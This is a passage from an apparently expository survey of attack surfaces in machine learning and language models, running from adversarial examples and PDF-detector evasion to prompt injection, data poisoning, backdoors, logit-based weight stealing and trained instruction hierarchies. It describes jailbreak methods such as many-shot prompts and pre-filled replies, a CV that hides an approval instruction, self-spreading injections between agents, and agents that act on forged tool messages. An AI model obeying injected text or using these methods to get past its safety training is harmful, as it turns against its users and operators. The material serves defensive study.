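The pipeline works well as a checklist for engineers, who can ask who supplies the training data, who can overwrite the weights file and what happens to the output. It was still in use in 2021, when the survey *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* listed seven kinds of attack by the stage they affect, from data collection to retraining. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) compares the framework of Papernot and colleagues with one by Biggio and Roli, and finds that both separate attacks during training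 from attacks on the finished model. It notes that this division suits classifiers trained on labelled examples better than other kinds of learning.

However, the map shows the model as a single box. In ordinary software, an engineer could use a call graph to find the exposed code inside the box, as Kurmus and colleagues did for the Linux kernel. A simple neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so all of its code is reachable, and an engineer cannot use a call graph to tell a harmless input from a dangerous one.

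### Wrong answers without a coding error

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, attacked a program that detects malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of objects, each labelled with keywords. The program counts how often each of about 100 keywords appears and combines the counts into a score:

g(x) = w · x + b

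Here *x* is the list of counts, *w* the list of weights learned in training and *b* a constant. The program classifies a file as malicious if the score is zero or higher.

Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy. The attacker therefore adds keywords with negative weights, starting with the most negative. Suppose a malicious file scores 3 and each added copy of one keyword subtracts 0.5. Seven copies bring the score to −0.5, and the file passes with its malicious code intact.

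The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, half for training and half for testing. They set the detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files. Adding only five to ten keywords to a malicious file almost always got it past the simplest detector, a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary. The added keyword was usually "/Linearized", which appears mainly in legitimate files.

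In another version of the experiment, the attacker had no copy of the detector and instead trained a substitute on 100 sample files and the detector's verdicts on them. Attacks designed against the substitute worked on the real detector almost as often as attacks designed with a copy of it.

The program in this experiment counted the keywords, applied the weights and calculated the result correctly. The attacker used only the file input, which exists to receive files from strangers. The attack did not need a programming error like the faulty address check in OpenSMTPD.

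Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described *adversarial examples* in image classifiers, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. These are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by a computer security researcher, shows a photograph that a classifier correctly labels as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After changes that people can hardly see, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

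Training uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the error most and then makes it. The attacker uses the same procedure to increase the error, changing the image instead of the weights.

Ordinary tests miss these mistakes because they measure average performance. Papernot and colleagues explain this using a standard guarantee from learning theory:

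P(|r(h\*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

In this formula, *r* is a model's expected error on examples from some probability distribution, *h\** is the best model of its kind and *ĥ* is the model that training produced. With enough training examples, the trained model is very likely to be nearly as good as the best one. But this guarantee applies only when future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't. Even a model with 100% accuracy can be wrong about inputs that almost never occur naturally, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

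### Robustness since 2013

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that the best image classifiers were still vulnerable almost a decade after these experiments. Ordinary software also has flaws, but the article points out that major operating systems had become difficult for most attackers to exploit, while learned models were often easy to exploit.

More capable models were not necessarily more robust. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. Here too, the attacker used only the intended interface, the moves of the game.

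*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* covers a slightly later period. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy under attack improved steadily until 2020, then levelled off for about four years despite thousands of papers on the subject. This evidence gives no sign that researchers were close to a solution, but it ends around 2024, so it does not establish how robust the image classifiers of 2025 and 2026 are.

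### The formal metric and a bare model

Adversarial examples exploit a model's internal computation. An attack surface metric for neural networks should therefore be sensitive to that computation, but Manadhata and Wing's metric is not.

Suppose a company runs two language models on identical servers. Both accept text and return text, and neither has tools or access to private files. Model A can only translate, while model B can also write working exploits. The metric describes each system as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩ of methods, channels and untrusted data items:

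| Part of the triple | Server with model A | Server with model B |
|---|---|---|
| M | Methods that receive the prompt, run the model and send the answer | The same |
| C | One network socket | The same |
| I | Stored files that the server reads, including the weights | The same files, with different numbers in the weights |

The weights differ, but the metric depends only on a file's type and who may read or write it. The two triples are therefore identical, so set inclusion cannot rank the servers. The damage potential-effort ratios cannot rank them either, because both run with the same privilege and accept requests from the same people.

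A small change can make the ranking misleading. If the company lets users of the translator upload documents as well as type text, model A's server gains a method that model B's server lacks, and the metric then rates the translator's attack surface as larger. The translator does have more ways in, but a company worried about misuse would care more about model B.

Manadhata and Wing limit the metric to comparisons between similar systems, such as two versions of the same product. Two servers that differ only in one file of numbers are nearly identical, so this restriction does not explain the problem.

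The theorem about potential attacks is no more informative, because every prompt counts as a potential attack, even a request for a cake recipe. It also depends only on which methods ran, not on the data they handled, so a request for a recipe and a request for an exploit both appear as "receive, run, reply".

Listing each of the model's abilities as a separate method would solve this, but the multiplexing problem prevents it because nobody has a complete list of those abilities.

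### Why counting inputs doesn't work

If the entry points are the same, one might try counting the possible inputs instead. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives rough figures of 100,000 possible tokens and a text of about 1,000 words. Treating each word as one token, the number of different prompts of that length is:

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

If the company halves the maximum length to 500 tokens, the number of possible prompts falls to 10^2,500, and only one prompt in 10^2,500 remains. This removes almost the entire attack surface as measured by the count, but it reduces the risk far less. The new limit may block some long attacks, but nearly all the prompts it removes are random strings of words, and a person can still ask for a working exploit in 20 tokens.

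Conversely, a defense can stop the attack people are using and leave the count practically unchanged. Suppose attackers rely on one sequence of ten tokens, and the company blocks every prompt that contains it. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 991 places where the sequence could start, and the chance of a match at any one of them is 1 in 10^50, so the filter removes only about one prompt in 10^47.

The PDF detector illustrates the same point with real data. Biggio and colleagues capped each of about 100 keyword counts at 100, which allows roughly 10^200 inputs. The attacker could tell from the weights which five or ten keywords to add, so didn't have to search those inputs.

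Weighting each input by how often it occurs would remove the random strings, but it would also give almost no weight to rare inputs that an attacker might choose. A classifier's average accuracy has the same weakness.

### Actual minus intended behaviour

Howard and colleagues had defined vulnerability as the difference between a system's actual and intended behaviour. Applying that definition to a model requires someone to specify the intended behaviour, although the definition might seem better suited to models because it covers a system's internals.

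This is difficult even for ordinary software. Manadhata and Wing define an error as a departure from the specification, but they concede that programmers rarely write formal specifications. Programmers manage without them because a short partial specification can cover a huge number of cases. For example, the rule that a mail server must reject an address with an invalid name and no domain applies to every such address, including ones nobody has thought of.

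Developers of a classifier start with labelled examples, which give the correct label only for those examples. For images, they can add the rule that a tiny change should not alter the label. This partial specification lets them say that the guacamole answer is wrong, but it applies only to images very close to a labelled one.

Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 3 until the classifier classified it as a 7. One version of the attack produced an image that looked like a mixture of the two digits, and neither the labels nor the rule about tiny changes determines whether classifying it as a 7 is an error. Errors are easier to identify for the PDF detector, since a file either contains a working exploit or does not.

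Language models are harder still. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, which the speaker doesn't know how to write. Researchers have instead searched for prompts that make the model begin its answer with words such as "Sure, here is how". This finds some attacks, but when the search fails, another prompt may still get the instructions.

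Developers could train a second model to judge the answers and use its verdicts in place of the intended behaviour. But the second model can also make mistakes that an attacker might exploit. If it approves a harmful answer, the subtraction shows no vulnerability.

The missing specification also affects defences. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults* is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) argues that machine learning needs verification and admission control before it can have such defaults. For a text model, someone would have to decide which prompts to admit, and a rule strict enough to exclude every attack might also exclude much of what users want to ask.

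### Measuring success under a fixed budget

A more practical answer is to attack the model and measure how often the attacks succeed. To compare models fairly, testers give each one the same attack budget, such as a number of attempts or a maximum change to the input. They don't have to list the model's abilities or count its inputs.

Biggio and colleagues used a measure of this kind. They plotted the share of malicious files that each detector missed against the number of keywords the attacker could add, from 0 to 50. At zero, this is an ordinary accuracy test. As the limit increases, a more secure detector's miss rate rises more slowly. Such a curve has an advantage over the formal metric because it can distinguish two models whose triples are identical.

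The curve also depends on the attack, even when the detector stays the same. At first, neural networks seemed much more robust than support vector machines. Their scores hardly changed in response to small changes in most malicious files, so gradient descent had no direction to follow and soon stopped. The researchers then added a term to the attack that drew each file towards known legitimate ones, which made it far more effective against the neural networks. The same term made the attack less effective against the linear detector.

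In a more extreme case from the talk, a defence published at a leading security conference had 92% accuracy on ordinary images and nearly 100% under its authors' own attack. This is suspicious because an attack should make a classifier less accurate. The speaker reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. Barreno and colleagues had warned in 2006 that scoring an algorithm against one type of attack would lead to an arms race, as adversaries devised attacks that the evaluation didn't cover.

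Test results also depend on the budget, meaning the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a test with ten attempts has about a 1% chance of finding the problem, while an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through. Testers can report results for several budgets, but they have to guess how much effort a real attacker will make.

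Finally, someone has to decide which attempts succeeded, which is again hard without a specification. Image researchers can generate attacks automatically with gradient descent and judge them automatically by comparing the model's output with the original label. The speaker claims to be able to check an image defence in two days, but doubts that anyone knows how to do the same for a language model. Text may be easier to defend because it has fewer possible inputs than images, but the speaker worries that nobody could tell whether a defence had worked.

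A success rate is useful for comparing versions of a model under the same attacks. It also gives a lower limit on what an attacker with the same budget could achieve, because a better attack may exist. But it cannot replace a measure of attack surface, because it omits undiscovered attacks, much as the bug counts that Howard rejected omitted undiscovered bugs. Closing a port stops even undiscovered attacks through it, whereas a model that has resisted 10,000 test prompts may still fail on the next one.

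## 2020–2026: the language model prompt and the other ways in

An attacker can only make a PDF detector do its one job badly, but a language model does whatever job its input describes. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that their model GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or correct grammar after reading a description of the task and a few examples, without further training. By 2022 the company was training models specifically to follow written instructions. Any text that reached such a model could change what it did, and developers soon connected models to e-mail, documents and the web, where strangers write much of the text.

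A language model can mistake data for instructions even without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues simulated an e-mail program built on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. They instructed the model to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. One message about a team-building event asked for a confirmation, and the model sent one, although the sender had meant the request for the human reader.

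### Prompt injection and SQL injection

In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison named the deliberate version of this problem *prompt injection*. The attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Greshake and colleagues described the *indirect* form in 2023. The attacker writes a web page or document that the system later reads, and needs no direct access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether each CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

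In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, whereas in an indirect injection the user is often the victim.

The name comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A poorly written website might look up an order by pasting the customer's name into a command, between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark in the name field ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of the entry as part of the command. The OpenSMTPD flaw had the same cause, since a sender's address became part of a command.

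Programmers prevent SQL injection with *parameterised queries*. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command without using the name, so nothing the visitor types as a name can alter that structure. The defence therefore doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

David C argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because a language model only predicts the next token and doesn't separate commands from values in its input. Developers can try to detect injections, mark untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but each method adds a distinction that the model itself lacks. Blocking known phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

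The post therefore compares the model to Hardy's confused deputy. Tymshare could change its compiler so that the program indicated whose authority it was using, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed. A system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

The post argues from how models work and gives no figures for how often injections succeed. It says only that prompt injection "may never" have a complete fix. Whether the two attacks differ in kind depends on whether anyone can build the missing distinction into a model, which researchers have begun to test.

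### Measuring the separation of instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues treat a model *g* as a function of two inputs, instructions and data. They take a task *s*, some data *d* and a *probe* *x*, which is a short unrelated instruction. They then compare the model's answers when the probe is among the data with its answers when the probe is among the instructions:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

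D measures the difference between two probability distributions over answers, and E is the average over many examples. If a model joined its two inputs into one text, both cases would give the same text and the score would be zero. A high score means the model treats the same words differently depending on which input they are in.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are too many possible answers. The researchers instead chose probes with a telltale answer. In one example, the task is to decide whether a paragraph about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the model's answer contains the word "murder", it has almost certainly followed the probe.

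The practical score uses only the cases where the telltale word appears when the probe is among the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the word does not appear when the probe is among the data. A second score, *utility*, is the share of all cases in which the model follows the probe when it is among the instructions. Suppose a model follows 800 of 1,000 probes placed among the instructions, and still follows 600 of those 800 when they are placed among the data. Its utility is 80% and its separation score is 200/800, or 25%.

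The test set has 9,160 examples. These are the results, in percent, for six of the nine models tested:

| Model | Separation, untreated | Separation, tailored prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, untreated | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | not tested | 79.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | not tested | 83.3 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 30.1 |
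| Phi-3 | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 16.5 |

The untreated scores make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers put the data where a user normally types, and developers train models to do what users ask. The tailored prompts are a fairer test because they state which text is data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. They helped GPT-4 a great deal and Phi-3 much less. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, since the researchers used it to write much of the test.

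*Fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower set of examples, raised separation above 93% in all seven models that received it, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 followed only 16.5% of the probes it should have, so it had become much worse at following instructions in general.

More capable models were not better at separating instructions from data. Without special measures, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5, and Llama-3 lower than Llama-2. Zverev and colleagues suggest that weaker models ignore some probes because they can't manage two tasks at once. If so, some of their apparent security comes from a lack of skill and would disappear as models improved.

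Even GPT-4, which scored 95.3%, followed a probe that it should only have processed in about 400 examples. The probes were harmless questions, not designed to get past a defence, so the score probably understates the risk, as a classifier's average accuracy does. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well 2026 models would do.

### A boundary inside the model

Zverev and colleagues concluded that a real solution might require changing the model's architecture. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried such a change in *ASIDE*. A model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. Normally a token has the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or a document, so the model has to use context to tell the two apart.

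In ASIDE, the software that assembles the input labels each token as instruction or data by its source. It then rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). Every word therefore has an instruction form and a data form. An attacker can write anything in a document but can't produce the instruction form, because the software assigns the form by source.

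The researchers fine-tuned several small open models with this change on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation but with markers around each block and a prompt explaining them. The rotation raised separation by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, mostly with little change in utility. It also reduced the average success of injections on four sets of test attacks:

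| Test set | Markers and prompt only | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

These results suggest a more exact version of the NCSC argument. A parameterised query guarantees that a value can't be mistaken for part of the command and that the database never executes the value. ASIDE provides something like the first guarantee but not the second, because the rotated tokens go through the same weights as the instructions, and the model has only learned from examples to treat them differently. That learning is imperfect, so more than a third of the unfamiliar attacks still worked.

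The method also needs software that can separate instructions from data. An e-mail program can label every incoming message as data, but a general chatbot often can't separate the two because a user may paste a letter and a request about it into the same box.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would still not stop attacks that contain no instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists false data as a separate way to attack an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. For example, an attacker might supply the wrong value for a payment. Even if the agent correctly treated the value as data, it would make the wrong payment. Parameterised queries don't protect a database from false entries either.

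### An inventory of entry points

A deployed model may receive text, pictures and training examples from many people. The table lists the main entry points. Its last column draws partly on Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, which classifies attacks by how long their effects persist.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What it reaches | How long an attack can last |
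|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer, or anyone who can change the developer's settings | Context window | Until someone replaces the prompt |
| User's message | The user | Context window | One conversation |
| Pre-filled reply | A customer whose interface allows it | Context window | One conversation |
| Images and audio | The user, or whoever controls what the system sees or hears | Context window, after conversion | Usually one session |
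| Files and retrieved pages | Anyone who can publish or share a document that the system may read | Context window | As long as the system can find the document |
| Tool descriptions and results | The tool's maker, or whoever supplies its data | Context window | Until someone removes or repairs the tool |
| Memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it stores | Context window of later sessions | Until someone deletes the entry |
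| Other agents' messages | The other agents, and anyone who controls them | The receiving agent's context window | As long as agents pass the message on |
| Fine-tuning interface | A paying customer | Weights | The life of that version |
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects | Weights | The life of the model |

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments on most of these entry points. The figures below come from that survey unless otherwise cited. The experiments used different tasks and definitions of success, so the percentages can't be used to rank the entry points by danger.

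The *system prompt* holds the developer's standing instructions, which the software places in the context window with every request. Outsiders normally can't edit it, but a developer may copy a prompt that someone else wrote. Pham and Le (2025) hid a condition in an ordinary-looking system prompt, so that the model gave false answers on chosen subjects but otherwise worked normally. An attacker may also be able to remove a prompt. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes attackers who prolong a conversation until the software drops the oldest text, including the safety rules, to make room.

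Some agents copy the user's words into the system prompt, where a model can be less likely to refuse a malicious request than if the same words were in the user's message. In a 2025 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4o refused every malicious request when it worked alone. The share of clear refusals fell to 53.3% when the researchers built it into a web agent that copied the user's goal into the system prompt, worked in several steps and read a running record of events. When they left the goal in the user's message and kept the other components, every jailbreak they tried failed.

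The *user's message* is the oldest route, and longer context windows give attackers more room to exploit it. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that hundreds of examples of harmful answers in one prompt could override a model's safety training. The effect grew steadily with the number of examples. Further safety training meant that the attack needed more examples, but did not prevent it.

Some interfaces let a customer write the first words of the model's answer, for instance to force a particular format. Such a *pre-filled reply* is open to attack because the model continues the text as if it had written those words itself. Qi and colleagues (2025) found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal depends heavily on its opening, so a customer who supplies a different opening can prevent it.

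*Images and audio* reach the model after software has converted them into a form it can process, so a filter that checks only text never examines them. In 2025 Wang and colleagues hijacked five different agents in more than 96% of attempts by making tiny changes to the pixels of web pages. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots, distinguishes this from an attack that uses a readable sign. A robot that wrongly obeys a sign has read it correctly but given it authority it shouldn't have, whereas distorted pixels or sound make the input itself false. A better camera or microphone might help against distorted input, but it wouldn't stop a robot from obeying the wrong sign.

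*Files and retrieved pages* are the usual route for indirect injection. Many systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the context window. In AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, Chen and colleagues altered fewer than 0.1% of the entries in such a collection. The search returned the altered text in 81.2% of attempts, and the agent did what the attackers wanted in 62.6%. In WASP, a set of tests for web agents, simple injections diverted agents from their task in up to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. The researchers called this "security by incompetence", and more capable agents might lose that protection.

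*Tools* add text to the model's context window through their results and through descriptions of what they do. The model reads the description first, so a tool can influence an agent before the agent has used it. MCPTox (2026) tested this by hiding instructions in the descriptions of tools from 45 real servers that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The attack succeeded in up to 72.8% of cases, and even the model that refused most often did so less than 3% of the time. More capable models were often more vulnerable because they followed the hidden instructions more reliably.

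*Memory* carries text from one session to another, so users who share a memory can write to each other's context windows. Kim and colleagues classify memory poisoning as an insider's attack, which assumes that the attacker can alter the store directly. Dong and colleagues' 2026 attack, MINJA, needed only ordinary questions, which led an agent to save misleading records and later retrieve them while working for another user. The agent saved the records in 98.2% of attempts and acted on them in 76.8%.

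*Messages from other agents* create a similar problem within a group of agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024) wrote an injection that instructed each agent to copy it into its own messages, so it spread through the group like a computer virus. He et al. (2025) altered messages in transit between agents and succeeded in more than 70% of attempts in most arrangements.

### Ways into the weights

The last two entry points change the model instead of its input. Several companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples without giving them the weights. In 2025 Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset in which 2% of the examples were harmful. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 94% to 4%. Fine-tuning changes only the customer's own version of the model, but any product built on that version has the same weakness.

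An attacker can *poison* a model's *training data* by adding examples meant to change how the model behaves, which can affect everyone who uses it. Fu and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning only 0.01% of the examples that teach a model which of two answers people prefer had a measurable effect. The effect grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share, so going from 0.01% to 0.1% added about as much as going from 0.1% to 1%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant.

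Some poisoned examples install a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ye and colleagues (2025) planted one in models that learn to find buttons and other objects on a screen. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary screens stayed the same. The backdoor still worked after fine-tuning on clean data.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker first alters the training data and later supplies the trigger. Liu and colleagues classify such an attack by the first *trust boundary* it crosses, the first point where an outsider makes part of the system untrustworthy. They therefore treat a backdoor as an attack through training, even if a typed word activates it. This rule helps defenders because blocking one trigger leaves the altered weights in place.

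### Exit points

Attackers also need a way to get information out, because an injection that makes an agent collect private files achieves little if the agent has nowhere to send them. An agent's answers, e-mails, web requests and saved files are all exit points. Shahriar and colleagues found that the attacker's aim included stealing data in 46.8% of 79 papers that stated an aim.

Less obvious exit points reveal the model itself. Along with the answer, some interfaces report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which help customers judge how certain a model is. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used these probabilities to recover one layer of weights from commercial models.

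The attack relies on how a model calculates its last step. The model has an internal list of *k* numbers, *v*, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, *z*, is a score for every token, which the model then converts into probabilities:

z = Wv

Suppose there are 50,000 tokens and *k* is 1,024. The model's 50,000 scores can vary in only 1,024 independent directions, because they are all computed from the same 1,024 numbers. Someone who collects the complete scores for more than 1,024 suitable prompts can count these directions to learn *k*. The same scores also give *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

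The interfaces showed only some of the scores, but they let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers combined these two features to work out the rest. For less than $20, they recovered the whole table for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that *k* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found *k* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its table would cost less than $2,000. A single layer is far from a working copy of a model, but the companies had kept these details secret.

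OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces. This was attack surface reduction of the kind Howard recommended in 2003. The reported probabilities and the adjustable scores were separate features, so the companies could restrict them without changing what the model could do. They can't restrict the model's answers in the same way, because the answers are the product they sell.

### Where researchers have looked

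Of the 86 papers on threats in their survey, Shahriar and colleagues could trace 74 to particular entry points. The other 12 include work on poisoned training data, so these counts say little about attacks on the weights. A paper can count under several headings:

- The user's message and the system prompt together appear in 56.8% of the papers, or about 42.
- Tool results appear in 24 papers.
- The environment an agent observes, such as a web page, a screen or its files, appears in 20.
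- Retrieved documents appear in 17.
- Messages between agents appear in five.
- No paper attacks *reflection*, the step in which an agent reviews its own reasoning and feeds the result back to itself.

The order partly reflects convenience, since testing a user's message requires only access to a model, whereas testing messages between agents requires several working agents. Standard tests are just as uneven. Of 25 papers that measure vulnerability, 14 cover tool results, one covers memory and none covers messages between agents. Liu and colleagues warn that in research on robots, the number of papers reflects researchers' attention, and a heavily studied entry point isn't necessarily the most dangerous one in practice. The same applies here, so the fact that only five papers study messages between agents isn't evidence that this route is safe.

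### One entry point or many

Eight of the ten entry points in the inventory lead to a context window. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, they are separate direct entry points that feed a single indirect one. This adds to Howard's multiplexing problem, in which one socket could conceal many functions, because many entry points also lead to the same function. Anyone who can write to any of them may be able to exploit a weakness in how the model handles instructions.

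*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) provides some evidence that models still respond differently to attacks through different routes. The researchers gave seven agents 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store assistance and travel booking, and attacked them through five routes: the user's request, the surrounding environment, memory, tool results and the system-level instructions. In the delivery tasks, attacks through the user's request succeeded 20.3% of the time on average, and attacks through the environment 11.1%. After the researchers added a reminder of the safety rules, these rates fell to 4.6% and 4.4%. With the same reminder, attacks through tool results still succeeded 45.3% of the time, and attacks through system-level instructions 43.4%.

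In one test, a forged message from an ordering tool led an agent to place an order without the user's confirmation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents trust tool results more than outside text. Longer reasoning before acting made this worse in most cases, apparently because the models found justifications for the forged instructions.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the route, because the researchers wrote different attacks for different routes. A forged system message may be more persuasive than a line in a product description wherever it appears. A cleaner test would put identical words in each place, as Chiang and colleagues did when they moved the user's goal in and out of the system prompt. That result and the separation scores both suggest that the source of a text influences how models treat it but doesn't reliably determine it. Developers have since tried to strengthen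 this influence by training models to rank their sources.

Engineers still have good reason to list the routes separately, because different people can write to each one and the owner can close them one at a time. An agent without memory can't carry a poisoned record into the next session, and someone who can only publish a web page can't reach an agent that reads only company documents. Closing a route blocks even injections that nobody has invented yet, just as closing a port blocks future exploits. But it also removes the function the route served, and the remaining routes still lead to the same model.

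Fine-tuning and training data should be counted separately from injections, because an injection affects the sessions in which the model reads it, while a change to the weights affects every session and remains after the owner closes the route the attacker used. The two groups can overlap. Boisvert and colleagues (2025) used an injection to corrupt an agent whose recorded work then served as training data for another agent. The attackers had written only to the first agent's context window, but training put the behaviour into the second agent's weights.

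## 2024–2026: training models to rank instructions by source

Operating system designers faced a similar problem decades earlier. Programs from many authors share one processor, and an untrusted program must not be able to take over the machine. Engineers gave each piece of running code a privilege level and built processors that enforce it. In 2024, developers began training language models to rank the text in their context windows in a comparable way.

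### Privilege levels in a processor

A processor stores the current privilege level in its own circuits. Intel-type processors use two bits, which allow four levels, from 0 for the operating system's kernel to 3 for ordinary programs. Most operating systems use only levels 0 and 3. Some instructions, such as those that change which memory a program can reach, work only at level 0. If an ordinary program tries to run one, the processor blocks the instruction and passes control to the kernel, which usually ends the program.

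A program that needs a file makes a *system call*. The processor raises the privilege level and, in the same step, jumps to an address that the kernel set in advance. The higher level therefore applies only while the kernel's code is running.

This check only compares numbers, so no text in the program can change the two bits and raise the level, even the sentence "I am the kernel" repeated a thousand times. The kernel's code can still have flaws, and attacks related to Spectre can leak data past such boundaries.

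### Teaching a ranking by example

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode. They proposed ranking the system message first, then the user's message, the model's own earlier output and, last, results from tools such as a web search. When two instructions conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked one, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

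The model still has to follow some instructions that rank below the system message. If a developer sets up a model to sell cars, it should answer in Spanish when a customer asks it to, but refuse to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues call the request for Spanish *aligned* with the developer's instructions and the request for a $1 car *misaligned*. A processor doesn't have to make this distinction, because its rules don't depend on what a request means.

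The researchers used other language models to generate most of the training examples:

| Type of example | What the model reads | Answer it learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned request | A request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split between the system and user messages | The poem that the whole request would have produced |
| Misaligned request | A user's attempt to break a developer's rule | An answer that keeps the rule, or a refusal |
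| Fixed task, such as translation | Text that contains an instruction | A translation of the text, including the instruction |
| Web search | Results with an injected instruction | The answer the model would have given without the injection |
| Question about the system message | A demand to repeat it, or a simple question such as whether the model has a browser | A refusal to the demand, an answer to the question |

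For fixed tasks, the researchers first warned a model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the examples in which the injection still worked, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the warning. For web searches, they trained a second model to write injections and rewarded it when it misled the first model. They treated every instruction in a web page as misaligned, which is simpler than judging each one but rules out some useful behaviour.

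The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version fine-tuned without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks that they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser, so the model had learned something more general than the examples. Training also worked much better than a system message that only listed the priorities.

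General ability hardly changed, but the model became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks or that asked simple questions about its system message. Wallace and colleagues didn't expect this to matter much in ordinary use, because they had designed both sets of test requests to provoke mistakes. They also warned that the model was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

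### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the *Model Spec*, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the higher level takes priority in a conflict. Developers and users can't override rules at the "root" or "system" level, such as the rule against helping someone make a bomb. Many other policies are defaults that can be overridden. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model for insulting jokes about himself.

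*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, gives the order of priority as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. Within a level, explicit instructions take priority over implied ones, and then later instructions take priority over earlier ones.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express a similar ranking as a procedure. They start with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the list from system to developer, user and tool. *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions at level *i*:

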